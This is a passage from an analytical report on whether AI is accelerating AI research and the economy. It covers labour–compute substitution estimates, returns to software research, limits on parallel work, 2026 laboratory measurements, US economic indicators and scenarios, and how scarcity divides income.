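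ln(*K* / *H*) = σ × ln(*w* / *r*) + (1 − σ) × ln *T* + constant

where *T* is the compute the company uses for training. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the result is compatible with zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

### Why counting experiments reverses the answer

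Suppose wages at a company rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, while its largest training run grows 1,000-fold and its research compute per researcher grows 380-fold.

| | Counting raw compute | Counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | falls to a tenth | rises 100-fold |
| Amount per researcher | rises 380-fold | falls by 62 percent |
| Spending relative to wages | rises 38-fold | rises 38-fold |
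| Elasticity this implies | 2.58 | 0.21 |

The company behaves the same way in both columns. In the first, it shifts spending towards an input that has become cheaper, as firms do when that input can replace another. In the second, each experiment costs 100 times as much relative to wages, yet the company cuts experiments per researcher by less than two-thirds. Firms accept such a price rise only when they can't do without the input.

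Spending data alone therefore can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu trust the data behind the first version more, but they note that adding training compute to the equation changed σ more than it should have if raw compute were the right input to count.

Better algorithms make both the experiments and the frontier model they have to match more productive, so the number of frontier-scale experiments stays the same. Better extrapolation from small tests would help. If people need tests at a thousandth of full scale and AI researchers could learn as much at a ten-thousandth, the same chips would support ten times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold the ability to extrapolate constant, so their low estimate doesn't rule out that AI could speed up research if it were much better than people at learning from small experiments.

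### An assumed ratio in the data

The weakest number in the study is its estimate of research compute, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could be badly wrong. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they apply that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments a company can run constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. Their equation also implies that the coefficient on training compute should equal 1 − σ, which would have been a useful check, but they don't report it.

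The first estimate varies more with the method. It is 2.30 for DeepMind alone, 1.49 for the years from 2020, and 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, though 0.89 is below one and the others are above it. The estimate based on experiments stays between −0.77 and 0.13. There are only 27 observations (the years listed for the four companies add up to 25). Also, companies that learned to use compute better may have raised both wages and compute without replacing one with the other.

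Neither number is very reliable, but comparing them shows that the dispute depends largely on how big an experiment has to be.

### Returns to software research

Even if labour can replace compute, acceleration also requires high enough returns to software research. "Returns" here means the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares its own estimate of these returns with earlier ones.

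| Software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Frontier AI, the paper's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. Chess and image recognition are also much narrower than the work of improving a general AI system, so their returns may be a poor guide to the returns from that work.

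The paper's own estimate divides the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth of laboratory staff, about 2.4-fold a year (both in logarithms). The staff figure is fairly solid. Efficiency is much harder to pin down:

- The compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen 3.2-fold a year. That would put the returns at about 1.4.
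- The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance has halved about every 8 months, which gives about 1.2.
- Improvements that help equally at any scale have added only about 9 percent a year, which gives about 0.1.

The last figure comes from a study that retrained old models with and without particular innovations. It found that most of the measured gain came from innovations that help more as models get larger. Some of the past growth in efficiency may therefore have depended on growing compute, and efficiency gains could slow if compute stopped growing.

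The calculation also overlooks growth in the compute used for experiments, because it counts researchers as the only input. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a formula taken from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. If research compute quadrupled each year while staff grew 2.4-fold, the returns to the two inputs together are 0.84 instead of 1.07. With compute fixed, a 1 percent rise in efficiency supplies 1 percent more AI labour, which raises efficiency by only another 0.46 percent, so the feedback loop fades quickly.

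### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

*Efficiency vs Capability* separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability, which most estimates of returns combine, and finds that an intelligence explosion needs both. If AI needs less computing power but learns no new tasks, the tasks that still require humans remain a bottleneck. If it learns new tasks but needs as much computing power as before, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the laboratory gains no additional researchers.

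The paper measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. It estimates from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the required value of one, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

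Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. In 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs, efficiency passed its threshold 56 percent of the time, capability 85 percent, and both together 49 percent. The paper warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

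The model leaves out compute for experiments, so even the 49 percent figure does not account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. It also counts AI with better judgment than the best human researchers only as an efficiency gain. That could understate the chance of an explosion, since better judgment about which ideas to test means fewer experiments are needed.

Ord argues that a model that never failed at the kind of task METR tests would have an infinite time horizon, but might still be bad at learning new skills or finding original ideas. Extrapolating the horizon may therefore overstate how much research AI is about to take over.

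Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity, because returns could rise or fall later. Returns above one are evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know how they are changing and how far developers can shorten each cycle of improvement. For takeoff speed, the next few doublings matter more than the final outcome. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

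### Limits on working in parallel

More researchers help only if a laboratory can divide the work among them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

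Standard growth models penalise duplicated work through the exponent λ. But they apply the same penalty at every scale, so in them a large enough team could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort a laboratory can use at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise this limit over time.

Suppose that each time AI efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers also doubles and the research needed for the next 1 percent improvement rises by 41 percent.

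| Rise in the number of researchers the laboratory can use | Change in the growth rate at each doubling |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | rises by 41 percent |
| 70 percent | rises by 20 percent |
| 41 percent | stays the same |

All three laboratories have the same number of AI researchers and face equally hard problems. The first two have explosive growth, though it is slower in the second, while the third settles into steady exponential growth. We can't distinguish between them using estimates of returns based on human teams.

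Trammell identifies two obstacles in AI research. Many computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side but don't make each run much shorter. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI should be better than people at some of this, since a new copy can start with everything another copy knows. But copies share blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

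Buying more chips could fix a shortage of compute but would do little for a laboratory whose experiments have to happen one after another. That sequence puts a ceiling on the speed of research, and nobody has measured how high the ceiling is for AI agents.

### What laboratories measured in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for each human working day, up from less than one before June. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, research labour would have roughly quadrupled. The first table suggests that, at fixed compute, this would raise research effort 1.9-fold with a σ of 0.89 and 2.3-fold with a σ of 2.58. No laboratory could reliably detect that difference, so the increase could show only whether σ is near zero.

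An agent's day of work is probably worth less than a human researcher's. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed still needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks in writing complex inference code, the software that runs finished models. That software helps determine how many AI researchers a chip can support, so agents are weakest at work that matters a lot for efficiency.

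OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company's compute had grown too, so this doesn't show that agents can replace chips. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

In August, new security rules at OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and the number of chips assigned to that work fell by 59 percent within a week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips quickly enough to offset about 85 percent of the drop. They evidently had experiments waiting, as one would expect if compute is scarce. This doesn't show how much research would slow down if researchers lost the chips.

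The best evidence on results comes from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks there and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

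Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But Anthropic also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli, who also wrote *Efficiency vs Capability*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 percent, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding of no bottleneck in sight also applies to a company whose compute is still growing.

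The same distinction reconciles two statements by Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities and reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if laboratories use a lot of compute to find algorithms that let the final training run need less compute. Slower growth in training runs would also ease the problem in Whitfill and Wu's second version, since frontier experiments become scarce when the frontier grows faster than the research budget.

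The laboratories' figures show that AI is speeding up research while compute grows. None of them shows what would happen if it stopped growing.

### Experiments that could settle it

A laboratory could estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, by assigning compute and AI help to research teams at random instead of giving the most promising projects more of both. Whitfill and Wu plan trials of this kind. In the simplest design, one group of teams works as usual, a second gets four times the research labour through AI agents, a third gets four times the compute, and a fourth gets both. If the two inputs start out equally important, the second group's pace would rise by about 20 percent if σ is 0.21, and by at least 90 percent if σ is 0.89 or above.

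Telling the higher values of σ apart takes a larger change in compute, which a laboratory could make cheaply by reducing how much a team can use. A team with 1 percent of its usual compute should work at about 1 percent of its normal pace if σ is 0.21, 7 percent if it is 0.89 and 35 percent if it is 2.58. Teams would have to work separately during the trial, because otherwise a team with little compute could benefit from ideas that another team had tested with plenty.

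Such a trial would mainly test work on small models, so it would need a second study of how well small experiments predict large ones. AI systems and human researchers could both use a laboratory's old small-scale results to predict which changes had worked in its largest models. If the AI systems made much better predictions from much smaller tests, the case for a compute bottleneck would be considerably weaker.

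Trammell suggests measuring the limit on parallel work by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time. The problem could be making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. The fixed time matters because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, and a longer trial would mix the two effects. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the limit rises.

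Some of the missing data already exist inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute and what share of AI research AI performs. A few years of such figures from several companies would replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

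## What economic statistics and forecasts show so far

AI may be speeding up research at a few laboratories, but by mid-2026 it had not visibly changed US economic growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a set of indicators last updated on July 1, shows output and productivity growth within their usual ranges. This is good evidence that the wider economy is not yet in a takeoff, but much weaker evidence about the next few years, because AI still does so little of the economy's work that even a very fast takeoff would be hard to see at this stage.

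### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) proposed six tests of whether computers are about to cause explosive growth. The tests come from a growth model in which computers and software can replace labour with an elasticity of substitution above one. In one simulation, the workforce stays constant, capital improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth stays fairly ordinary for decades, then rises sharply after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, at around the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

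These are the results for the United States from an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2017):

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | close to one, too uncertain to say which side | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | peaked in the 1950s, about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | negative |
| Capital share rising | up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | positive |
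| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | ratio falling slowly since 1960 | negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | rising, mostly through intellectual property | positive |
| Fast productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | no broad acceleration outside information technology | negative |

Even the positive results implied that a singularity was many decades away. Rising 0.47 percentage points a year, the capital share would take about 85 years to go from 40 to 80 percent, reaching that level around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in the published version.

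The tests are better at showing that an acceleration has not begun than at predicting when one will. Nordhaus projected past trends in a straight line, but the theory he was testing predicts that they will bend upwards. In the most extreme of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, described below, the capital share rises by 15 points in less than four years, which would take 32 years on Nordhaus's trend.

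### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity, the capital share and information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution and hidden productivity growth because nobody publishes regular, reliable estimates of them. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, which could move either way. The ratio could rise if firms built many data centres before getting much out of them, but it could fall if machines that no longer needed workers each produced more.

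The lab added several other series and now tracks twelve. It has renamed the project from the Takeoff Tracker to the Transformation Tracker.

| Evidence of transformation, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | real interest rates; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
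| Neutral | growth of output, of labour productivity and of total factor productivity; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
| Contradictory | none |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June version had two strong, three mild and seven neutral readings. In July, only the reading for real interest rates changed, from neutral to mild.

To classify an indicator, the lab compares it with a simulated range:

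1. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from it.
2. It uses that pattern to simulate many alternative histories, and refits the trend to each one to allow for error in the original estimate.
3. It simulates the years after 2019 on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator has fluctuated around its 2010 level since.
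4. It compares the actual average over the past year with the simulated ones. A reading at or above the 80th percentile is mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th is strong. A reading at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory.

The choice of 2010 matters a great deal because the simulated range is centred on that year's value. Suppose a share was 35 percent in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 points a year since the 1990s. By 2026 it is 39.8 percent, which could easily count as strong evidence even though the trend hasn't changed. The lab deliberately counts such cases because it regards the persistence of an old trend as evidence too. But its notes describe both of the strong readings as continuing a historical upward trend, so neither shows that anything new began with modern AI.

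A few readings would also pass the cut-offs by chance. If nothing had changed and the twelve indicators moved independently, two or three of them would be at or above the 80th percentile, but six are. Without the two long-running trends, four out of ten are, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. These comparisons are rough because the indicators overlap.

The supply-chain measures directly test whether machines are building machines. Suppose that for a $100 device, $60 goes to the factory's owners, $20 to its workers and $20 to a supplier, who splits it equally between capital and labour. Capital's share along the whole chain is then 70 percent. At 100 percent, machines would be reproducing themselves without any paid human work. In electronics the share is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign of this yet.

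### Other reasons for a rising capital share

Capital's share of income would have to approach 100 percent if machines took over nearly all work, but it can also rise without any automation. Nordhaus counted all income other than workers' pay as capital income, including rent on housing, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed. He noted that some economists attribute much of the increase in capital's share to housing or mismeasurement. Companies that face less competition can also charge more, and the extra profit counts as capital income.

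The capital share can stay almost flat while automation continues, as Jones and Tonetti found for US private business between 1950 and 2000. It is therefore a poor early signal of automation, though it is a useful check on claims that machines already do nearly everything.

### Productivity and data-centre investment

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford lab, saw a productivity revival in the US data for 2025. He thought that AI was moving from experiments to practical use, and described a small group of users who finish weeks of work in hours. He cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. His lab's tracker still rated productivity growth as neutral in July. Both assessments can be right, because productivity growth varies so much that one good year is weak evidence of a trend.

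It could take years to confirm from productivity statistics that AI has raised growth. As a rough calculation, suppose annual productivity growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, independently each year. If AI added one point to annual growth, it would typically take about four years for average growth over the period to exceed the 95th percentile of what would be normal without AI. If AI added half a point, it would take about 16 years.

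Output can respond sooner, because GDP includes the construction of data centres whether or not anyone later makes good use of them. Suppose that in a $30 trillion economy, spending on data centres rises from $400 billion to $700 billion in a year, and half the increase goes on imported chips. GDP excludes the imports, so the remaining $150 billion adds half a point to growth. If spending stays at $700 billion the following year, it adds nothing. If it falls back to $400 billion, it subtracts half a point. A construction boom can therefore look like the start of a takeoff in the output figures, and economists can tell whether it was one only from later productivity.

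### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records might show a change before national totals do. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 25,000 firms that use ADP for payroll. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment at these firms has grown by 1.1 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and risen by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI instead of working alongside it. An August update (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) puts the total fall for young workers in the more exposed occupations at about 11 percent by June 2026.

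A fall of this size barely affects total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the sample, so even if all of them had been in exposed jobs, an 11 percent drop would have reduced the sample's total employment by less than 1 percent. The sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, so it misses any jobs young people found at new companies.

It isn't clear that AI caused the fall. The lab cites a Danish study that found the same pattern by age, but no difference between firms that encouraged AI use and firms that didn't. Another study it cites found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, sees no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far, according to Fortune (2026). Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate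 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The unemployment rate could understate the problem, though, because graduates who can't find office jobs may take other work or go back to university.

### Which indicators should move first

The order in which statistics change depends on what limits the pace of takeoff. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal group possible indicators into families and point out that financial markets can move early because they reflect expectations. For instance, people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise before incomes do. The table extends this idea to the bottlenecks discussed in earlier sections.

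| What limits the pace | Should move first | Should move later |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | capability tests, developers' spending | almost all national statistics |
| Computing capacity | chip rents, then computing's share of equipment | productivity |
| Adoption by firms | software investment, while measured productivity may dip | productivity |
| Tasks only people can do | relative wages in those jobs | total output |
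| Machines and energy | prices of equipment and electricity, then the amounts produced | total output |
| Buyers | investment as a share of output, interest rates | consumer spending |

The July readings look most like the second and third rows. Computing equipment, software and electricity generation are up, but productivity isn't. One would expect this pattern in the early years of either a successful build-out or an investment boom that never pays off.

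A severe shortage could also keep an indicator neutral. The tracker measures how much electricity power stations generate, not its price or the capacity to produce it. If data centres needed twice as much power but the grid could not supply it, generation would hardly change.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios for the US economy in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, a company that sells AI. They say their views aren't necessarily the company's. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and McCrory, one of the five authors, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

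In the model, AI can affect only cognitive work before 2030. Managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers do this work, and they make up 62 percent of employment. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Unemployment rises because displaced workers take time to find other jobs and wages in cognitive jobs adjust slowly.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
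|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all workers' tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
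| **GDP growth in the year to 2030** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Labour share (60% today)** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Unemployment (3.8% in normal times)** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| **Unemployment among cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The gain in total factor productivity is roughly the labour share multiplied by the share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use it on those tasks, and the gain on each use. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent, where 0.45 is the logarithm of a 57 percent gain. GDP rises by more than 3 percent because AI makes capital more profitable, so firms add 14 percent more of it. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 21 to 43 percent, depending on how easily the economy can supply the extra capital.

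The same formula shows why AI's effect is so hard to find in today's statistics. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 percent of workers' tasks and that people use it for those tasks 10 percent of the time, so AI plays a part in 1.4 percent of the work. With the substantial scenario's gain per use, AI has raised productivity by about 0.3 percent in total, which is much too little to notice. All three scenarios start from almost the same point. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that in the modest scenario, AI's effect would be hard to see in macroeconomic data even later on.

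Measures of AI use should show which scenario is unfolding sooner than GDP will. If the model's adoption curves are right, AI will be involved in about 2 percent of workers' tasks at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. The Stanford lab finds that reported use has generally risen so far, but some recent workplace surveys show a decline.

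Even the extreme scenario falls short of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output would take more than four years to double at the scenario's 2030 growth rate. That rate lasts only if AI keeps spreading to more work. But the model leaves out several things that could speed up growth, including robots and research that helps AI take over more tasks. In the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, a figure Korinek and colleagues regard as a likely lower bound. The model also leaves out financial crises and the possibility that unemployed workers spend less, either of which could slow growth.

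### Whether forecasters disagree about AI

Published forecasts cover nearly the whole range of these scenarios. Korinek and colleagues place estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the OECD close to the modest scenario. Forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023, such as an extra 1.5 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth, correspond to the substantial scenario. Models that start from growth in computing power, including Davidson's and GATE, correspond to the extreme scenario. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth is close to the substantial scenario, even though Moll has bet against explosive growth.

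These positions partly reflect different views of AI itself. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that a general AI system able to outperform most people at both mental and physical tasks would arrive in 2062. By late 2024, that forecast had moved to 2032, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought at the time that powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026, though his definition was slightly different. But replacing the modest scenario's assumptions in the formula one at a time shows that economic growth depends on more than when AI gains these abilities.

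| Assumptions | Gain in productivity by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 0.7% |
| AI can affect as many tasks as in the extreme scenario | 1.8% |
| The gain on each use is also as large | 4.8% |
| People also use AI as often | 14.4% |

Two forecasters who agree completely about what AI will be able to do could still give estimates of its effect on productivity that differ by a factor of three, because one expects firms to use it more. The other differences together make a factor of almost seven, and they are mostly about AI. Forecasters might agree more than they realise if they published these numbers separately.

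Assumptions about growth can matter even more than assumptions about AI. Anton Korinek and Charles Jones, who both worked on the scenarios, have also worked on models with very different results. Korinek co-wrote Davidson and colleagues' model of explosive growth, and Jones developed the weak-link simulations with Tonetti. The largest difference is whether automated research feeds back into further automation, which the scenarios leave out.

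The public is as divided as the experts. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran the model on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who answered all the necessary questions, so the results leave out most of those who were unsure. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 10 percent.

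Some claims about AI's economic effects seem to conflict only because they cover different periods. Fortune contrasted McCrory's finding of no significant effect on jobs with Amodei's warnings about jobs, but McCrory was describing the labour market up to mid-2026 and Amodei was talking about the future. Many prominent economists now take seriously the possibility of a very large economic change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signers, who include sixteen Nobel laureates, could endorse it without agreeing on how likely that is.

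### What GDP misses and what has not happened

Some of AI's benefits will never appear in GDP. If a family does its tax return with a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $200, the family is better off but GDP is $200 lower. Research inside a company is also hard to value, so statisticians usually count it at cost. A discovery that took $1,000 of computing adds about $1,000 to GDP at first, however important it later becomes.

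Productivity statistics can capture the gains from most business uses. If a bank uses AI to process the same number of loans with half the staff, its measured productivity rises even if the AI was free. In his sixth test, Nordhaus argued that unmeasured improvements in information technology should therefore speed up measured productivity growth in the industries that use it, but he found no broad acceleration up to 2014. The Stanford readings suggest that productivity growth in the whole economy had still not accelerated by mid-2026.

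Benefits that GDP misses would also have to be enormous to hide a takeoff. Suppose the US economy grew by 10 percent a year while measured GDP grew by 2 percent. The missing 8 percent would be worth about $2.4 trillion after one year, or roughly $18,000 for each of the country's 130 million households, and the gap would widen the next year. Free help with tax returns, homework and medical questions may be worth a lot to some families, but hardly $18,000 a year to the average one.

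## Who captures the value under each kind of shortage

A takeoff that doubled national income could double workers' pay, or it could leave their pay unchanged and enrich the owners of chips or land. In a competitive market, each unit of an input is paid what one more unit would add to output. Income therefore goes to whoever supplies the input that is scarce and hard to replace, and it shifts to other suppliers when a different input becomes the bottleneck.

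### How scarcity divides income

Suppose an economy produces everything with AI labour *N* and human labour *L*, which start with equal shares of income. Count each as a multiple of its starting quantity. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, their relative pay per unit is

pay of AI labour / pay of human labour = (*N* / *L*)^(−1/σ)

Income is pay times quantity, so multiplying both sides by *N* / *L* gives

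income of AI labour / income of human labour = (*N* / *L*)^((σ−1)/σ)

If AI labour grows tenfold and σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of AI income to other income is 0.1 and AI's share of income is about 9 percent. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, the ratio is 3.16 and AI's share is about 76 percent.

| After AI labour grows tenfold | Output | Income of AI owners | Income of workers | AI's share |
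|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| σ = 0.5 | 182 | 17 | 165 | 9% |
| σ = 1 | 316 | 158 | 158 | 50% |
| σ = 2 | 433 | 329 | 104 | 76% |
| Perfect substitutes | 550 | 500 | 50 | 91% |

At a σ of 2, workers' share of income halves, but their income doubles because output more than quadruples. Of these cases, only perfect substitution leaves workers no better off.

At a σ of 0.5, the owners of AI labour earn a third of what they earned before they expanded. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell compares such owners to people who own oases in a desert. Any one of them gains by digging another, but once they have all done so, water is so cheap that their combined income is lower. With the numbers in the table, AI owners' joint income is highest at the starting quantity, so a cartel would not expand, and workers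 get their 165 only if the owners compete.

### What happened to income from computers

Information technology offers a historical test. Its share of income has fallen from about 3.7 percent before the dot-com boom to about 3 percent, which Jones attributes to rapid price declines.

That fall is much smaller than the formula predicts for a low σ. If the amount of computing grew a thousandfold relative to other inputs, its share at a σ of 0.5 should have dropped from 3.7 percent to about 0.004 percent. But the formula assumes a fixed set of tasks, and firms kept finding new tasks for computers. Those new uses protected the income of computer owners, while cheaper computing benefited everyone who used it.

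Spending on AI has risen even as prices have fallen. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months. After a price cut that large, customers have to buy 12.5 times as much for revenue to stay level. The paper cites an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. In October 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was 27 times that amount.

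This doesn't show that σ is above one for AI. Korinek and Vipra point out that any successful new technology grows faster than the economy at first, because it starts from nothing. Computers' share of income also rose for a while before falling.

### Who gains from each shortage

| Scarce input | Who gains most | Who gains less or loses | What would end the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research talent | top researchers | laboratories, which pay higher salaries | AI that can do the research |
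| Chips and memory | chip makers, and cloud firms that bought early | laboratories that rent chips, users | new factories, more efficient models |
| Adoption know-how and licences | integrators, licence holders, firms with useful data | laboratories, customers | AI that installs itself, more licences |
| Energy and land | owners of power plants and good sites | cloud firms, other electricity users | new power supply, use of remote sites |
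| Human-only tasks | workers who can do them | owners of abundant machines | further automation, retraining |
| None, because machines can make and do everything | owners of capital | people who live on wages alone | shared ownership, redistribution |

The winners can change quickly. Suppose every AI processor needs one unit of memory, and factories can make a million processors a year but only 800,000 units of memory. Buyers compete for memory, so its makers can raise their prices, while 200,000 processors go unsold. If memory production then rises to 1.2 million units, processors become the bottleneck and their makers can raise prices instead.

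### Researchers and chips

In a February 2026 talk, Jones called talented people the scarce input in an automated firm. Training a frontier AI researcher takes years, so when laboratories want more researchers, salaries rise long before the supply does. Korinek and Vipra describe the resulting salaries as exorbitant. New laboratories must also pay a premium to hire from the leaders, because researchers want to work with each other and with plenty of computing power. A laboratory with many chips can therefore attract researchers more easily.

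Chips may now be scarcer than researchers. If the earlier rough guess is right, another dollar spent on compute advances research as much as another ten dollars spent on salaries.

Korinek and Vipra found that market power differed most between chips and models. In February 2024, an analyst estimated Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98 percent. The laboratories that bought those chips competed so hard that the prices they charged barely covered their running costs. In such a market, most of what customers pay for AI goes to suppliers further up the chain.

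Anthropic's 2026 figures show commitments due by the end of 2030 that average more than $100 billion a year, nearly all for computing. Its revenue run rate was $81 billion. Even if its revenue doubled, more than half could go to suppliers of computing. How much of that is profit depends on the suppliers' own costs, which for a cloud firm include chips, buildings and electricity.

Long contracts also determine who gains when prices change. If a laboratory has agreed to rent chips at $2 an hour and the market price rises to $4, the laboratory saves $2 an hour. If the market price falls to $1, the cloud firm gains $1 an hour because the laboratory still pays $2.

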